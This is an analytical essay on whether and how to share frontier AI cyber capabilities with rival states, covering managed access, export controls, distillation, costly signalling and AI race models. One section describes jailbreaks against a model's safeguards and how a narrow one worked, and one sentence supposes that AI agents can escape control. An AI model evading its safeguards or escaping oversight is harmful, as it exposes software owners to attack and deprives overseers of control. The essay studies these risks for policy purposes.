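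Complex devices also depend on tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together because they can't fully write it down, so these devices are harder to share. Ding argues that scientists can share this knowledge without giving away secrets only if they have already built trust through technical cooperation. American laboratories had such relationships with Russian ones after the Cold War and shared complex safety technology with them, but they did not share it with China in the 1990s.

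A software patch is like the early locks because the recipient only has to install it. Safeguards that stop a frontier model from helping attackers are more like the later locks, because engineers would have to fit them to the recipient's model and would learn how that model works as they did so.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

President Reagan made a much larger offer in the 1980s when he offered to share the results of his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) with the Soviet Union. SDI, announced in 1983, was a research programme on systems to shoot down nuclear missiles. Reagan wanted both countries to be able to rely on defence instead of the threat of retaliation.

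The US Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records that Reagan proposed a binding treaty to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik on the morning of 12 October. Under the treaty, the United States would share research that showed defensive potential. Reagan said it would do so out of self-interest, because technology open to everyone "would be a threat to no one." He compared missile defence to the gas masks that people kept after governments outlawed poison gas.

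Gorbachev instead wanted both countries to stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the 1972 agreement limiting missile defences, for at least ten years while they made deep cuts in their nuclear forces. SDI research could continue during that time, but only in laboratories. When Secretary of State George Shultz read out a proposal for a cooperative transition to defences, Gorbachev interrupted to say that the Soviets did not recognise the concept.

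He had several reasons to distrust the offer. According to the Nuclear Museum's account of the leaders' earlier meeting in Geneva, he feared that SDI would give the United States a first-strike advantage. A shield that could stop 500 warheads would do little against a Soviet attack with 10,000. But if an American first strike had left the Soviet Union with only 600, the same shield could stop most of the retaliation. Sharing the shield would not have solved this problem, because each side would then have gained the same advantage from striking first. Reagan's gas mask comparison makes more sense once missiles have been eliminated, when a defence would only have to stop the few that somebody had hidden.

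The Soviets also worried that tests in space could lead to offensive weapons there, according to RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University. Gorbachev's third reason was American trade policy. The previous afternoon he had told Reagan that he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or dairy equipment.

The timing made the promise harder to believe. Reagan was offering technology that did not yet exist and had a little over two years left in office, so a successor would have had to keep his word. That successor would also have had a good reason to break the promise, since detailed knowledge of the shield would have shown the Soviets how to get past it. The idea of a permissive action link needed no promise, because nobody could take it back once McNaughton had described it.

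### Project Glasswing's access rules

Managed access, which lets chosen users work with a system without handing it over, lies between the two. The user benefits immediately but depends on the owner to keep providing access. The largest recent trial of managed access is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that gives selected defenders access to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners on 7 April, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to the model. They were all to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source programs. The expected work included testing compiled programs without their source code and simulating attacks (penetration testing). Partners used the model through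 Anthropic or large cloud providers, so they never needed a copy. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which it would charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet security requirements before gaining access. The company estimated that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people. The first group had already found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

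On 6 October Anthropic announced a broader scheme with three tiers. Qualifying security professionals apply for the tier that suits their work and get the company's most capable models with fewer automatic blocks on cyber tasks. The Glasswing partners move into a tier called Specialized Access.

The programme therefore controls misuse mainly by choosing its users. A bank that wants to test its own defences needs the model to behave like an attacker, so Anthropic can't simply block such requests. Anthropic has to trust that the bank is what it claims to be and will test only its own systems. Rival governments rarely trust each other's companies that much.

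### The request in Singapore

Anthropic had already excluded Chinese users before it built Mythos Preview. *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, says the company extended its ban in September 2025 to overseas firms that might be under Chinese control. Highload's *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos* explains that the restriction is based on ownership, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by opening an office elsewhere.

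In April 2026, at a meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank reportedly asked Anthropic staff to change this policy so that China could use Mythos. Anthropic refused. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, organised the meeting.

The story comes from a *New York Times* report of 12 May. Ámbito's *China intentó acceder a un avanzado modelo de inteligencia artificial de Anthropic*, an Argentine summary, attributes it to people familiar with the conversations. Accounts in several languages repeat the story, but they all rely on the same report, so they don't corroborate it. Anthropic's ban on Chinese users is on the public record, but what was said in Singapore is not.

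The request did not formally come from the Chinese government. Ámbito reports that American officials thought Beijing had probably approved it, and that staff at the White House's National Security Council took it as a sign that China would try different routes to American technology. That is possible, but people also use unofficial meetings to float ideas at little risk. None of these accounts mentions an offer of safeguards, such as limiting the model to Chinese hospitals or letting Anthropic inspect its use. A request with such conditions would have better tested whether any form of access was acceptable.

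### The export directive of June 2026

Two months later, the US government cut off access for users far beyond China. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an export control order on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for all customers but kept its other models available.

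A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order's existence and effect are therefore well established, but the reasons for it are not. Anthropic says the letter cited national security without giving details. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the company had received only spoken evidence.

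According to an unconfirmed report by the news site Semafor, relayed in Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine aurait accédé au modèle IA* (2026), the government acted partly because it also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. A Reuters article, carried by the South China Morning Post as *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), described a more general concern about military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries. These explanations are compatible, since an official who feared Chinese access would care more about weak safeguards.

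The government eased the order on 26 June, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026), which cites a Commerce Department letter seen by Reuters. An unnamed source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions, including many of the largest American corporations, would get Mythos 5. On the same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and had shared details of its first users with the authorities. By August, Anthropic and the administration had reached a resolution, according to *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, a Bloomberg article in The Business Times.

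Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of their users. The episode also reveals a weakness of managed access for a rival. A foreign hospital that relied on either model to check its software lost the service that evening, through no fault of its own. China would have to expect to lose access in the same way during any crisis with the United States, when it would most need the protection.

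### Distillation

An owner can switch off access, but it can't recall the answers that users have already saved. Those answers are the raw material for distillation. The user sends the strong model many questions $x_i$, saves its answers $y_i$, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ of a weaker model to make the same answers more likely:

$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

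Here $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the weaker model gives answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$. The sum falls as the weaker model gets better at reproducing the original's answers. The user never sees the original's weights, and the weaker model might learn only the skills shown in the collected answers.

Normal defensive work with a flaw-finding model produces answers that could be used to train a student model. A company that scans its own code collects thousands of examples of how the model searches. At Glasswing's listed price, $1 million buys up to 8 billion tokens of output. Whether that would be enough to copy the skill depends on the quality of the answers and of the student model, but it is a large collection to gather without doing anything unusual.

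The owner can limit how many queries each user makes, look for suspicious patterns, or return only the finished patch without the steps that led to it. Hiding the steps gives someone trying to copy the model less to learn from, but it also makes a defender's work harder, because software maintainers want to know why a change is needed.

The public evidence of distillation in 2026 is mostly accusations by competitors. The Business Times reports that Anthropic accused several Chinese developers, including the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, of improperly training on Claude's outputs. OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints about Chinese rivals, according to Highload. In July, Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on developers found to have stolen intellectual property, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a system said to rival some of the best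 American models. But a strong model doesn't prove copying, since its developers may have improved it through their own research.

These accusations concern Claude models and American systems in general, and they do not establish that anyone has copied Mythos's hacking skills. They show that American developers already believe some Chinese users get around their ban. Open access for Chinese companies would make copying easier, though it would also let the developer see who was asking the questions.

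### Getting around the safeguards

The other leak is a jailbreak, which a user can attempt without a second model by phrasing a forbidden request to get past the model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden help, while a narrow one works only in particular circumstances.

Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release and found no universal jailbreak. The company still suspected that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant, and thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It therefore tried to ensure that narrow jailbreaks would yield little and universal ones would be hard to produce. It also kept customer data for 30 days to detect and stop attacks.

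The jailbreak behind the June order was narrow, by Anthropic's account. It was essentially a request for the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

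The government has not published its account, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problem was. The reported request still shows why safeguards are a weak basis for sharing with a rival. An honest defender would ask the same thing, so a model that refuses is of little use for repairing software. If the model complies, though, an attacker can make the same request about stolen code to find its flaws.

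Ten days before the order, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for the general release of a model with Mythos-level cyber skills. Its later defence of Fable 5 is consistent with this. Many users had found that model's safeguards too broad, because they stopped attackers partly by refusing defenders' requests as well. A rival given a model with those safeguards would therefore get limited help with defence. If it had Glasswing's level of access instead, it would not need a jailbreak to use the model for attacks.

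### Beijing's case for access and Washington's case against

Unnamed sources told The Business Times that officials in Beijing feared models like Mythos could become offensive weapons, and asked why Anthropic denied China their use "for normal purposes." Protecting infrastructure would be the easiest of those purposes to justify. Chinese hospitals and power companies run many of the same programs as American ones, and they face attacks from criminals as well as states. If such models spread to attackers, defenders without them will be at a disadvantage.

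Anthropic's own statements support much of this argument. In June it warned that other companies would soon have models of this class and might release them without safeguards. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need the most advanced tools to protect themselves, and it did not suggest that Chinese software would be exempt from the danger.

Washington argues first that the ability to find flaws overlaps with the ability to exploit them. A Chinese company could also share its access with military intelligence, whatever its contract says. Anthropic's launch announcement named China among the states whose cyberattacks had threatened infrastructure. To accept Beijing's case, an American official would have to believe that the Chinese user is a genuine defender, will remain one, and can resist its government.

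Access would also carry a risk for China, because a Chinese bank using an American model would send its source code to an American company and get back a list of its own weaknesses. Under the rules for Fable 5, the developer would keep that exchange for 30 days. Wu Xinbo, who directs American studies at Fudan University, told Bloomberg that Chinese concerns about American AI companies include their ability to collect customer data and share it with the US government or military. Running the model in a secure enclave might hide the code from Anthropic, but it would prevent Anthropic from watching for misuse.

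On balance, Washington's argument against unrestricted access to the model is stronger. But Beijing can learn little about American aims from the refusal, because an owner would refuse access whether it planned to attack China or only feared a Chinese attack. The Business Times reports that Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, also proposed restricting access, through a tiered system based on future models' power and risk.

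Beijing's point about shared danger survives the objection, however. Chinese defenders need repaired software, and they can have that without the model.

### Sending patches instead of the model

Some of this sharing already happens without an agreement. Mythos Preview, an American model that Chinese companies may not use, found flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel. Once maintainers published patches, anyone in China could install them, so the model has made some Chinese companies' computers safer.

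A government could go further and give its rival early warning of a patch, or a report on a flaw that nobody has repaired yet. Early warning gives the rival time to prepare, but it also gives the rival's hackers time to attack everyone still waiting for the patch. The earlier tests on Linux flaws suggest that a capable model can sometimes turn a patch into an exploit within a day, so even a short head start matters. A report on an unrepaired flaw is worse, because it usually includes an input that triggers the flaw and offers no protection.

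A report of a flaw sent to a Chinese software maker would probably reach the Chinese government, because rules in force since 2021 require makers of network products to tell the industry ministry about flaws within two days of learning of them. American officials would fear that China's intelligence services would read the report before users had a fix. Chinese officials have a similar reason to distrust an early warning from Washington, since the NSA might have used the flaw before the warning was sent.

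For software that both sides use, the safest course is to send patches through the software's usual maintainers and release them to everyone at once. The rival can inspect a change to open-source code for a hidden backdoor, and it doesn't have to install anything that came directly from a hostile government. The two governments could add a short public list of patches that hospitals and power companies should install first. Attackers would read the list too, but they can already study the patches, while slow defenders often don't know where to begin.

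Each patch also reassures the rival a little, because the discloser gives up a way into the rival's computers. The rival may still wonder whether the discloser gave away its least useful flaws and kept the best. It could partly check this by searching an agreed program with its own model before the patches arrive. Suppose its model finds 50 flaws, and the discloser later reports 40 of them. The discloser has then reported an estimated 80 percent of the flaws the rival could find for itself, with an uncertainty range of roughly 67 to 89 percent. If a discloser with a much stronger model reported only five of the 50, the rival would have grounds for suspicion, though the two models might be good at finding different flaws. The check doesn't cover flaws that only the stronger model can find.

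The bigger obstacle may be the shortage of people to do the repairs. Chinese companies already contribute code to Linux, so their engineers could help. But to help before the patches are public, they would have to see the unrepaired flaws, which raises the same problem as early reports. They could instead review and test finished patches, adapt them to older versions of the software, and help users install them.

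The arrangement works best for software that both countries depend on, because each has its own reason to want flaws fixed. It is much less likely to cover a control system used only in Chinese power stations. An American agency that found a flaw there would give up a possible weapon by reporting it, without making any American system safer.

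## Predicting how rival states and developers will respond

If the agency reported that flaw anyway, Beijing would be alarmed to learn that American tools can find weaknesses in Chinese power stations, but reassured that the Americans gave one up and got nothing in return. Most disclosures change what a rival believes about both the discloser's ability and its intentions, and one change can alarm the rival while the other reassures it.

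### Two beliefs at once

An honest display of defence can make a rival more afraid. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a state has a powerful flaw-finding model, and a 30 percent chance that the state is hostile. If the rival treats the two questions as unrelated, the threat it perceives, meaning the chance that it faces a hostile state with such a model, is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

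The state then uses the model to repair a hundred flaws in front of foreign observers. Assume that nobody could fake this, so the rival is now certain that the model exists. What it learns about intentions depends on how often each kind of owner would stage such a display. A peaceful owner might do it 90 percent of the time. A hostile owner also wants to look harmless, so suppose it would do it 80 percent of the time. Bayes' rule then gives

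$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{display}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 0.28.$$

The rival now thinks slightly better of the state, but it no longer has doubts about the model, so the threat it perceives has risen from 0.12 to 0.28.

Suppose the display forces the state to give up something useful only to an attacker, so that a hostile owner would stage it just 20 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 0.06/0.69, or about 0.09. The threat the rival perceives has fallen by about a quarter, even though it has learned that the model exists.

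With these starting beliefs, a display lowers the perceived threat only if a peaceful owner is more than about three times as likely as a hostile one to stage it. Reassurance is easiest when the rival already assumes the capability exists, because the required ratio is then much lower. If a rival is 95 percent sure that the model exists, its perceived threat starts at 0.285, and even the weak display lowers it slightly, to 0.276.

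The example omits the possibility that a rival will see the model itself as a sign of hostility, because it wonders why a peaceful state would build one. In that case, the display would have to do even more to reassure the rival.

### Signals that a hostile owner would avoid

The second display reassures the rival because a hostile owner would lose more by making it than a peaceful one would. Political scientists call an act a costly signal when its cost makes it informative or binding. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of cost.

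| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Only if it breaks its word | A public promise that would damage its reputation if broken |
| **Sunk** | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| **Installment** | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a military base in an ally's country |
| **Reducible** | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Assets held in escrow, which it forfeits if it attacks |

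Their formal model shows why the timing matters. A state expects AI to give it a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the power to get its way on everything indefinitely. Its rival can start a war now to prevent this. Let $V$ be what an aggressive state would gain by using the advantage against its rival, and $m$ the cost of the signal. If the state incurs $m$ only by breaking a promise not to use the advantage, it gains $V - m$ by using the advantage and 0 by restraining itself. A cost of at least $V$ therefore restrains even an aggressive state. The rival never learns which kind of state it faces, but it doesn't need to know, because both kinds make the promise and keep it.

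If the state has already sunk the cost $m$, using the advantage brings $V - m$ and restraint brings $-m$, so using it gains the state $V$ however large $m$ was. An aggressive state also has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, so it will pay any sunk cost that a restrained state would. In this model, the rival therefore learns nothing from the payment.

Promises may not restrain an aggressive state, because $V$, its gain from breaking them, may be enormous. If the state stands to gain 100 and loses 30 by breaking a promise, it will make the promise, wait until it has the advantage, and then break its word. Its voters may not mind a lie told to a foreign adversary, and other countries may no longer be strong enough to punish it. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift* problem: a loss that looks large today may be trivial next to what the state could gain once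 AI has made it much more powerful.

The *type shift* problem is that intentions change. Elections replace governments, and holding power can change leaders. Suppose the stronger display has lowered the rival's estimate of hostility to 9 percent, but a peaceful government has a 5 percent chance of turning hostile each year, and hostile governments never become peaceful. After four years the estimate is back to about 26 percent, close to where it started.

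Reassurance can still work despite both problems. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, and a rival that shares those doubts needs less convincing. The signal only has to reassure the rival enough that it doesn't start a war, perhaps just until it catches up. Regular diplomacy also helps with type shift, because each meeting gives the rival fresh evidence of what the current government wants. Private assurances alone are weak, since an aggressive government can give them just as easily.

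Repairing flaws compares well with most of these signals because a hostile owner loses weapons by doing it, while a peaceful one loses some working time. But an owner that has found thousands of flaws can give up fifty and still attack, and its next model will find more.

A developer's signal also may not bind its government. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of American state power. In 2026 Anthropic's limits on military use of its models led US officials to ban the federal government from using its technology. The Business Times reports that the dispute began when the company demanded extra safeguards, and that Anthropic was challenging the ban in court. A company eager to help with attacks would have been very unlikely to insist on such limits, so the dispute, like the second display, was good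 evidence of restraint. But it was evidence only about Anthropic, and Beijing also has to consider what Washington could order, buy from another company or build for itself.

### When rivals know each other's progress

A frightened rival may hurry to build a similar model and neglect safety. Theorists disagree about whether a rival becomes more reckless when it knows how far ahead or behind it is.

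*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level between 0 and $\mu$, then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the level of enmity between teams. At $e = 1$, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

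For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Range of skill ($\mu$) | Enmity ($e$) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When both skill levels are public, the danger comes from close races. The leader's safety level equals its lead in skill divided by the enmity between the teams, capped at 1. If the enmity is 1, a lead of 0.9 leaves a 10 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80 percent chance. When teams know only their own skill, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if the others are weak too.

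Total ignorance is never worse than the alternatives, but a developer can hardly avoid knowing what its own model can do. The practical choice is therefore between private knowledge and openness, the last two columns. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the danger, but they acknowledge in the body of the paper that openness is safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and the teams do not hate each other, as the first row shows.

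Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this set-up but added luck. In their version, state $i$ beats state $j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}},$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms, $k$ is a state's skill minus its safety, and $m$ is the *decisiveness* of the race. With $m = 1$, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning. With $m = 20$ it gives 98 percent.

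In a very decisive race between bitter enemies, they agree with Armstrong and colleagues that public knowledge is more dangerous than private. As luck becomes more important, cutting corners improves a state's odds less, so two states that know they are close stop doing it, and public knowledge becomes safer. In the case they plot, this switch happens at about $m = 6$, where a lead of 0.2 gives a 77 percent chance of winning.

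AI development doesn't fit clearly at either end of this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with technologies that improve on existing ones in predictable steps, which describes recent language models fairly well. But both models also assume a single prize, whereas several developers have reached similar cyber skills within months of each other. The American and Chinese governments may not agree on what they are competing for. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers see a "winner-takes-all race", while his colleague Scott Kennedy said the Chinese believe in "multiple races". If they are right, news of a close rival would probably alarm Washington more than Beijing.

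Both models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption in an extension where the loser's carelessness can also cause one. Each state then bears only part of the blame for an accident, so it takes less care. When both states affect safety equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows its own skill, they put up to 45 percent less effort into safety. This version fits AI better, because any developer's agents can escape control.

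### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four Cold War cases. In two of them, the rivals were close. The public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to speed up an American programme he had given low priority. South Africa avoided provoking a race by building its nuclear weapons in secret, completing the first in 1979.

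In the other two cases, the gap was large or looked large. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have stayed out of a race they would clearly lose. In the 1950s, however, the United States responded to an apparent Soviet lead in missiles by quickly building its own. Khrushchev had boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that Moscow could have hundreds by 1959. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four.

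Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that Washington might have held back if Khrushchev had backed up his boast of a missile lead with evidence. But he had no lead, and even after learning this, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The case is good evidence that an empty boast can provoke a rival, but it does little to support the idea that accurate information calms one.

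Publishing proof of a commanding lead could discourage some rivals but make a bitter one desperate. *Safety Not Guaranteed* uses another formal model and finds that a lagging state holds off using a risky technology until it catches up, if the competitors are only moderately hostile or that state is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a large gap is more dangerous in the same model when the competitors are very hostile.

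### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

A developer may care more about whether its rival is still training than about the rival's score. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from their exchange and models two firms that can each stop improving their technology but can't restart.

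Each firm compares the profit from developing further with the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' income. If another month of development would raise profits by 5 percent and carries a 3 percent risk of ruin, it continues. Once the risk passes 5 percent, it would rather stop, as long as the other firm stops too. When each firm can see immediately whether the other has stopped, neither goes beyond that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and follow.

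This reasoning is weaker when news of a stop is delayed. If the news arrives very slowly, a firm that stops loses ground for too long, and both firms may race until the disaster happens. With faster news, both eventually stop, but each wants the other to stop first. Under certain conditions, the technology then goes past the stopping point by an amount that shrinks proportionally as the average delay shrinks.

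Each firm must also believe that the other would stop. If each thinks the other may be a fanatic that never stops, low trust always leads to disaster, while high trust makes an endless race between two sensible firms very unlikely. At moderate trust, either outcome is possible, and faster news can at first make matters worse because it encourages each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Stopping becomes the better choice only when news travels even faster.

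If the model is right, a developer that has paused should quickly disclose the pause as well as its test scores. Proving a pause is harder than publishing a score, because the developer must show that the paused work isn't continuing anywhere, including in hidden data centres.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some idea of how competitors react when they can watch each other. In the experiment, 338 people raced in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them a step and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately but raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

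The two main predictions failed. Players chose the unsafe option about as often at a maximum risk of 60 percent as at 90 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. In the fullest analyses, the odds were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high.

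The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made players safer to a statistically significant degree in one version of the analysis ($p = 0.048$) but not in another ($p = 0.113$). Every player could also see the other's moves, so the experiment didn't test the effect of secrecy. It does suggest that people become more careless when they see evidence that a rival is careless, which matters for developers that publish accounts of their own accidents or accuse others of cutting corners.

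### Reactions to Mythos Preview

The announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 quickly changed beliefs about AI capabilities. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos: China Reacts* (2026) found few Chinese commentators loudly doubting Anthropic's claims, although Chinese users know Claude as "anti-China AI". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair". He said leaders of top Chinese laboratories had complained about their shortage of computing power before Mythos appeared. The announcement may therefore have confirmed these leaders' existing sense that they were behind.

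The revival of the US–China talks is the response most clearly linked to the disclosure. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in May that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing. But the visit itself gave both governments an occasion to talk, and the newspaper got the Mythos explanation only from American officials.

The Mythos disclosure probably changed minds in Washington more than in Beijing. It gave the American government evidence about its own country's technology that theoretical warnings had not provided. Xi had appeared to favour an emergency channel in 2023, but at the Geneva talks the following year the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese tend to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". He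 had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but it showed little interest until, in his words, "the past few weeks".

American confidence may also have helped. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's belief in an American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve the talks, which have continued since September. This fits what Emery-Xu and colleagues predict, that competitors ease off when they believe they are far apart, though one analyst's view of Trump is weak evidence.

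The cause of the anxiety in Beijing by August is harder to identify. The Business Times' unnamed sources named Mythos, so the model was clearly part of it. But they also complained that Anthropic had refused China access, a restriction that the refused request in Singapore and the June export directive had by then made much more visible. American officials had also threatened sanctions over copied models, and the Pentagon had added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to a list of firms it accused of supporting the Chinese military. Amodei had called the Chinese Communist Party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments. Any of these would have raised Beijing's estimate of hostile intent, even if Anthropic had published nothing about Mythos.

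According to the same sources, Beijing was not preparing immediate action against American developers, but it was drawing up possible measures in case Washington moved against Chinese companies. Chen Yixin's September article named OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber alongside Mythos, but *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) points out that he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. He based his argument on what the models can do. The first display in the worked example would produce the same reaction, leaving a rival certain of the ability and still suspicious of its owner.

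Competing developers were also building models with strong cyber skills, but little of this can count as a reaction to Anthropic. Developing a frontier model takes many months, so a competitor that matched Mythos on cyber tests soon after April must have started before then. At Anthropic, cyber skill improved along with general coding ability, and the same presumably happens at other developers that improve coding. The announcement may have affected what competitors emphasised, such as offering a version specifically for cyber work, and how carefully they released their models, but OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to.

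*Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes Chinese security firms and elite universities building autonomous AI agents and training specialists to counter systems like Mythos. The article presents this work as a direct response that covers both attack and defence, but it comes from a trade site with a dramatic style. Chinese security companies would also have wanted such agents to sell to customers worried about ordinary criminals. If the article is broadly right, a visible lead discouraged some Chinese technologists and spurred others to act.

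### How long withholding keeps an advantage

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open models would match its announced capabilities between about 7 August and 7 November 2026.

Other estimates are similar. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected Mythos-level models to be widely available within six to twelve months. These figures measure different things, so their agreement is only rough support.

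The lag could be longer if a model's owner withholds it, because Chinese developers can't train on its answers. In April the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models in this way. Tests also measure the ability to find and exploit known flaws better than the ability to find new ones, where Mythos seemed strongest. A Chinese open model might therefore match Mythos's scores but be worse at finding new flaws.

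The lag may also be shorter. The comparison covers only the models that Chinese companies have published, and the companies or their government may have better ones in private. A rival state can also steal a model or hire people who know how to build one.

A developer's private lead over its rivals is longer than its public lead. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) explains that companies keep leading models in-house for months before release, while staff test them and may already use them in their work. A developer that waits three months before announcing a model could have used it for seven to ten months before an open rival appears.

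Withholding therefore gives defenders a limited time, and in 2026 they used only part of it. By 2 November, almost seven months after the announcement, Anthropic knew of patches for only about 12 percent of the open-source flaws it had reported. At that average pace, patching the rest would take about four more years. Patching seems to have sped up since June, so it will probably take less time than that, but it would have to become far faster to finish before Mythos-level models spread. Finding more people to make repairs would help more than keeping the model restricted for longer.

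A lag of this length also limits what a state gains by hiding results. A rival that could learn something important from a score in April may learn almost nothing from it by November, when it can run a comparable model of its own. A state that has since moved on to a better model keeps its overall lead even if it discloses the old score.

### What a rival assumes about models it cannot see

Showing no display also changes a rival's beliefs. In the worked example, a rival that sees no display has to consider that the other state might have the model and be hiding it. How the rival's beliefs change depends on which display it was expecting.

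| Display the rival expected | Perceived threat if the state stages it | Perceived threat if it stays silent | Perceived threat if it stays silent and the model leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that 80% of hostile owners and 90% of peaceful owners would stage | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| One that 20% of hostile owners and 90% of peaceful owners would stage | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.77 |

In the first row, a peaceful state that wants to alarm its rival as little as possible should stay silent only if the chance of a leak is below roughly 55 to 60 percent. Most owners, peaceful or hostile, would have shown the model, so a rival that sees nothing concludes that it probably doesn't exist. After a leak, the rival knows that the state had the model and hid it, which hostile owners do twice as often as peaceful ones.

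In the second row, silence is worse even if nothing leaks, because nearly every peaceful owner would have staged the display and the rival takes its absence as a bad sign. A convincing way to show peaceful intentions therefore puts pressure on everyone who declines to use it, including a state that stays silent only to protect trade secrets.

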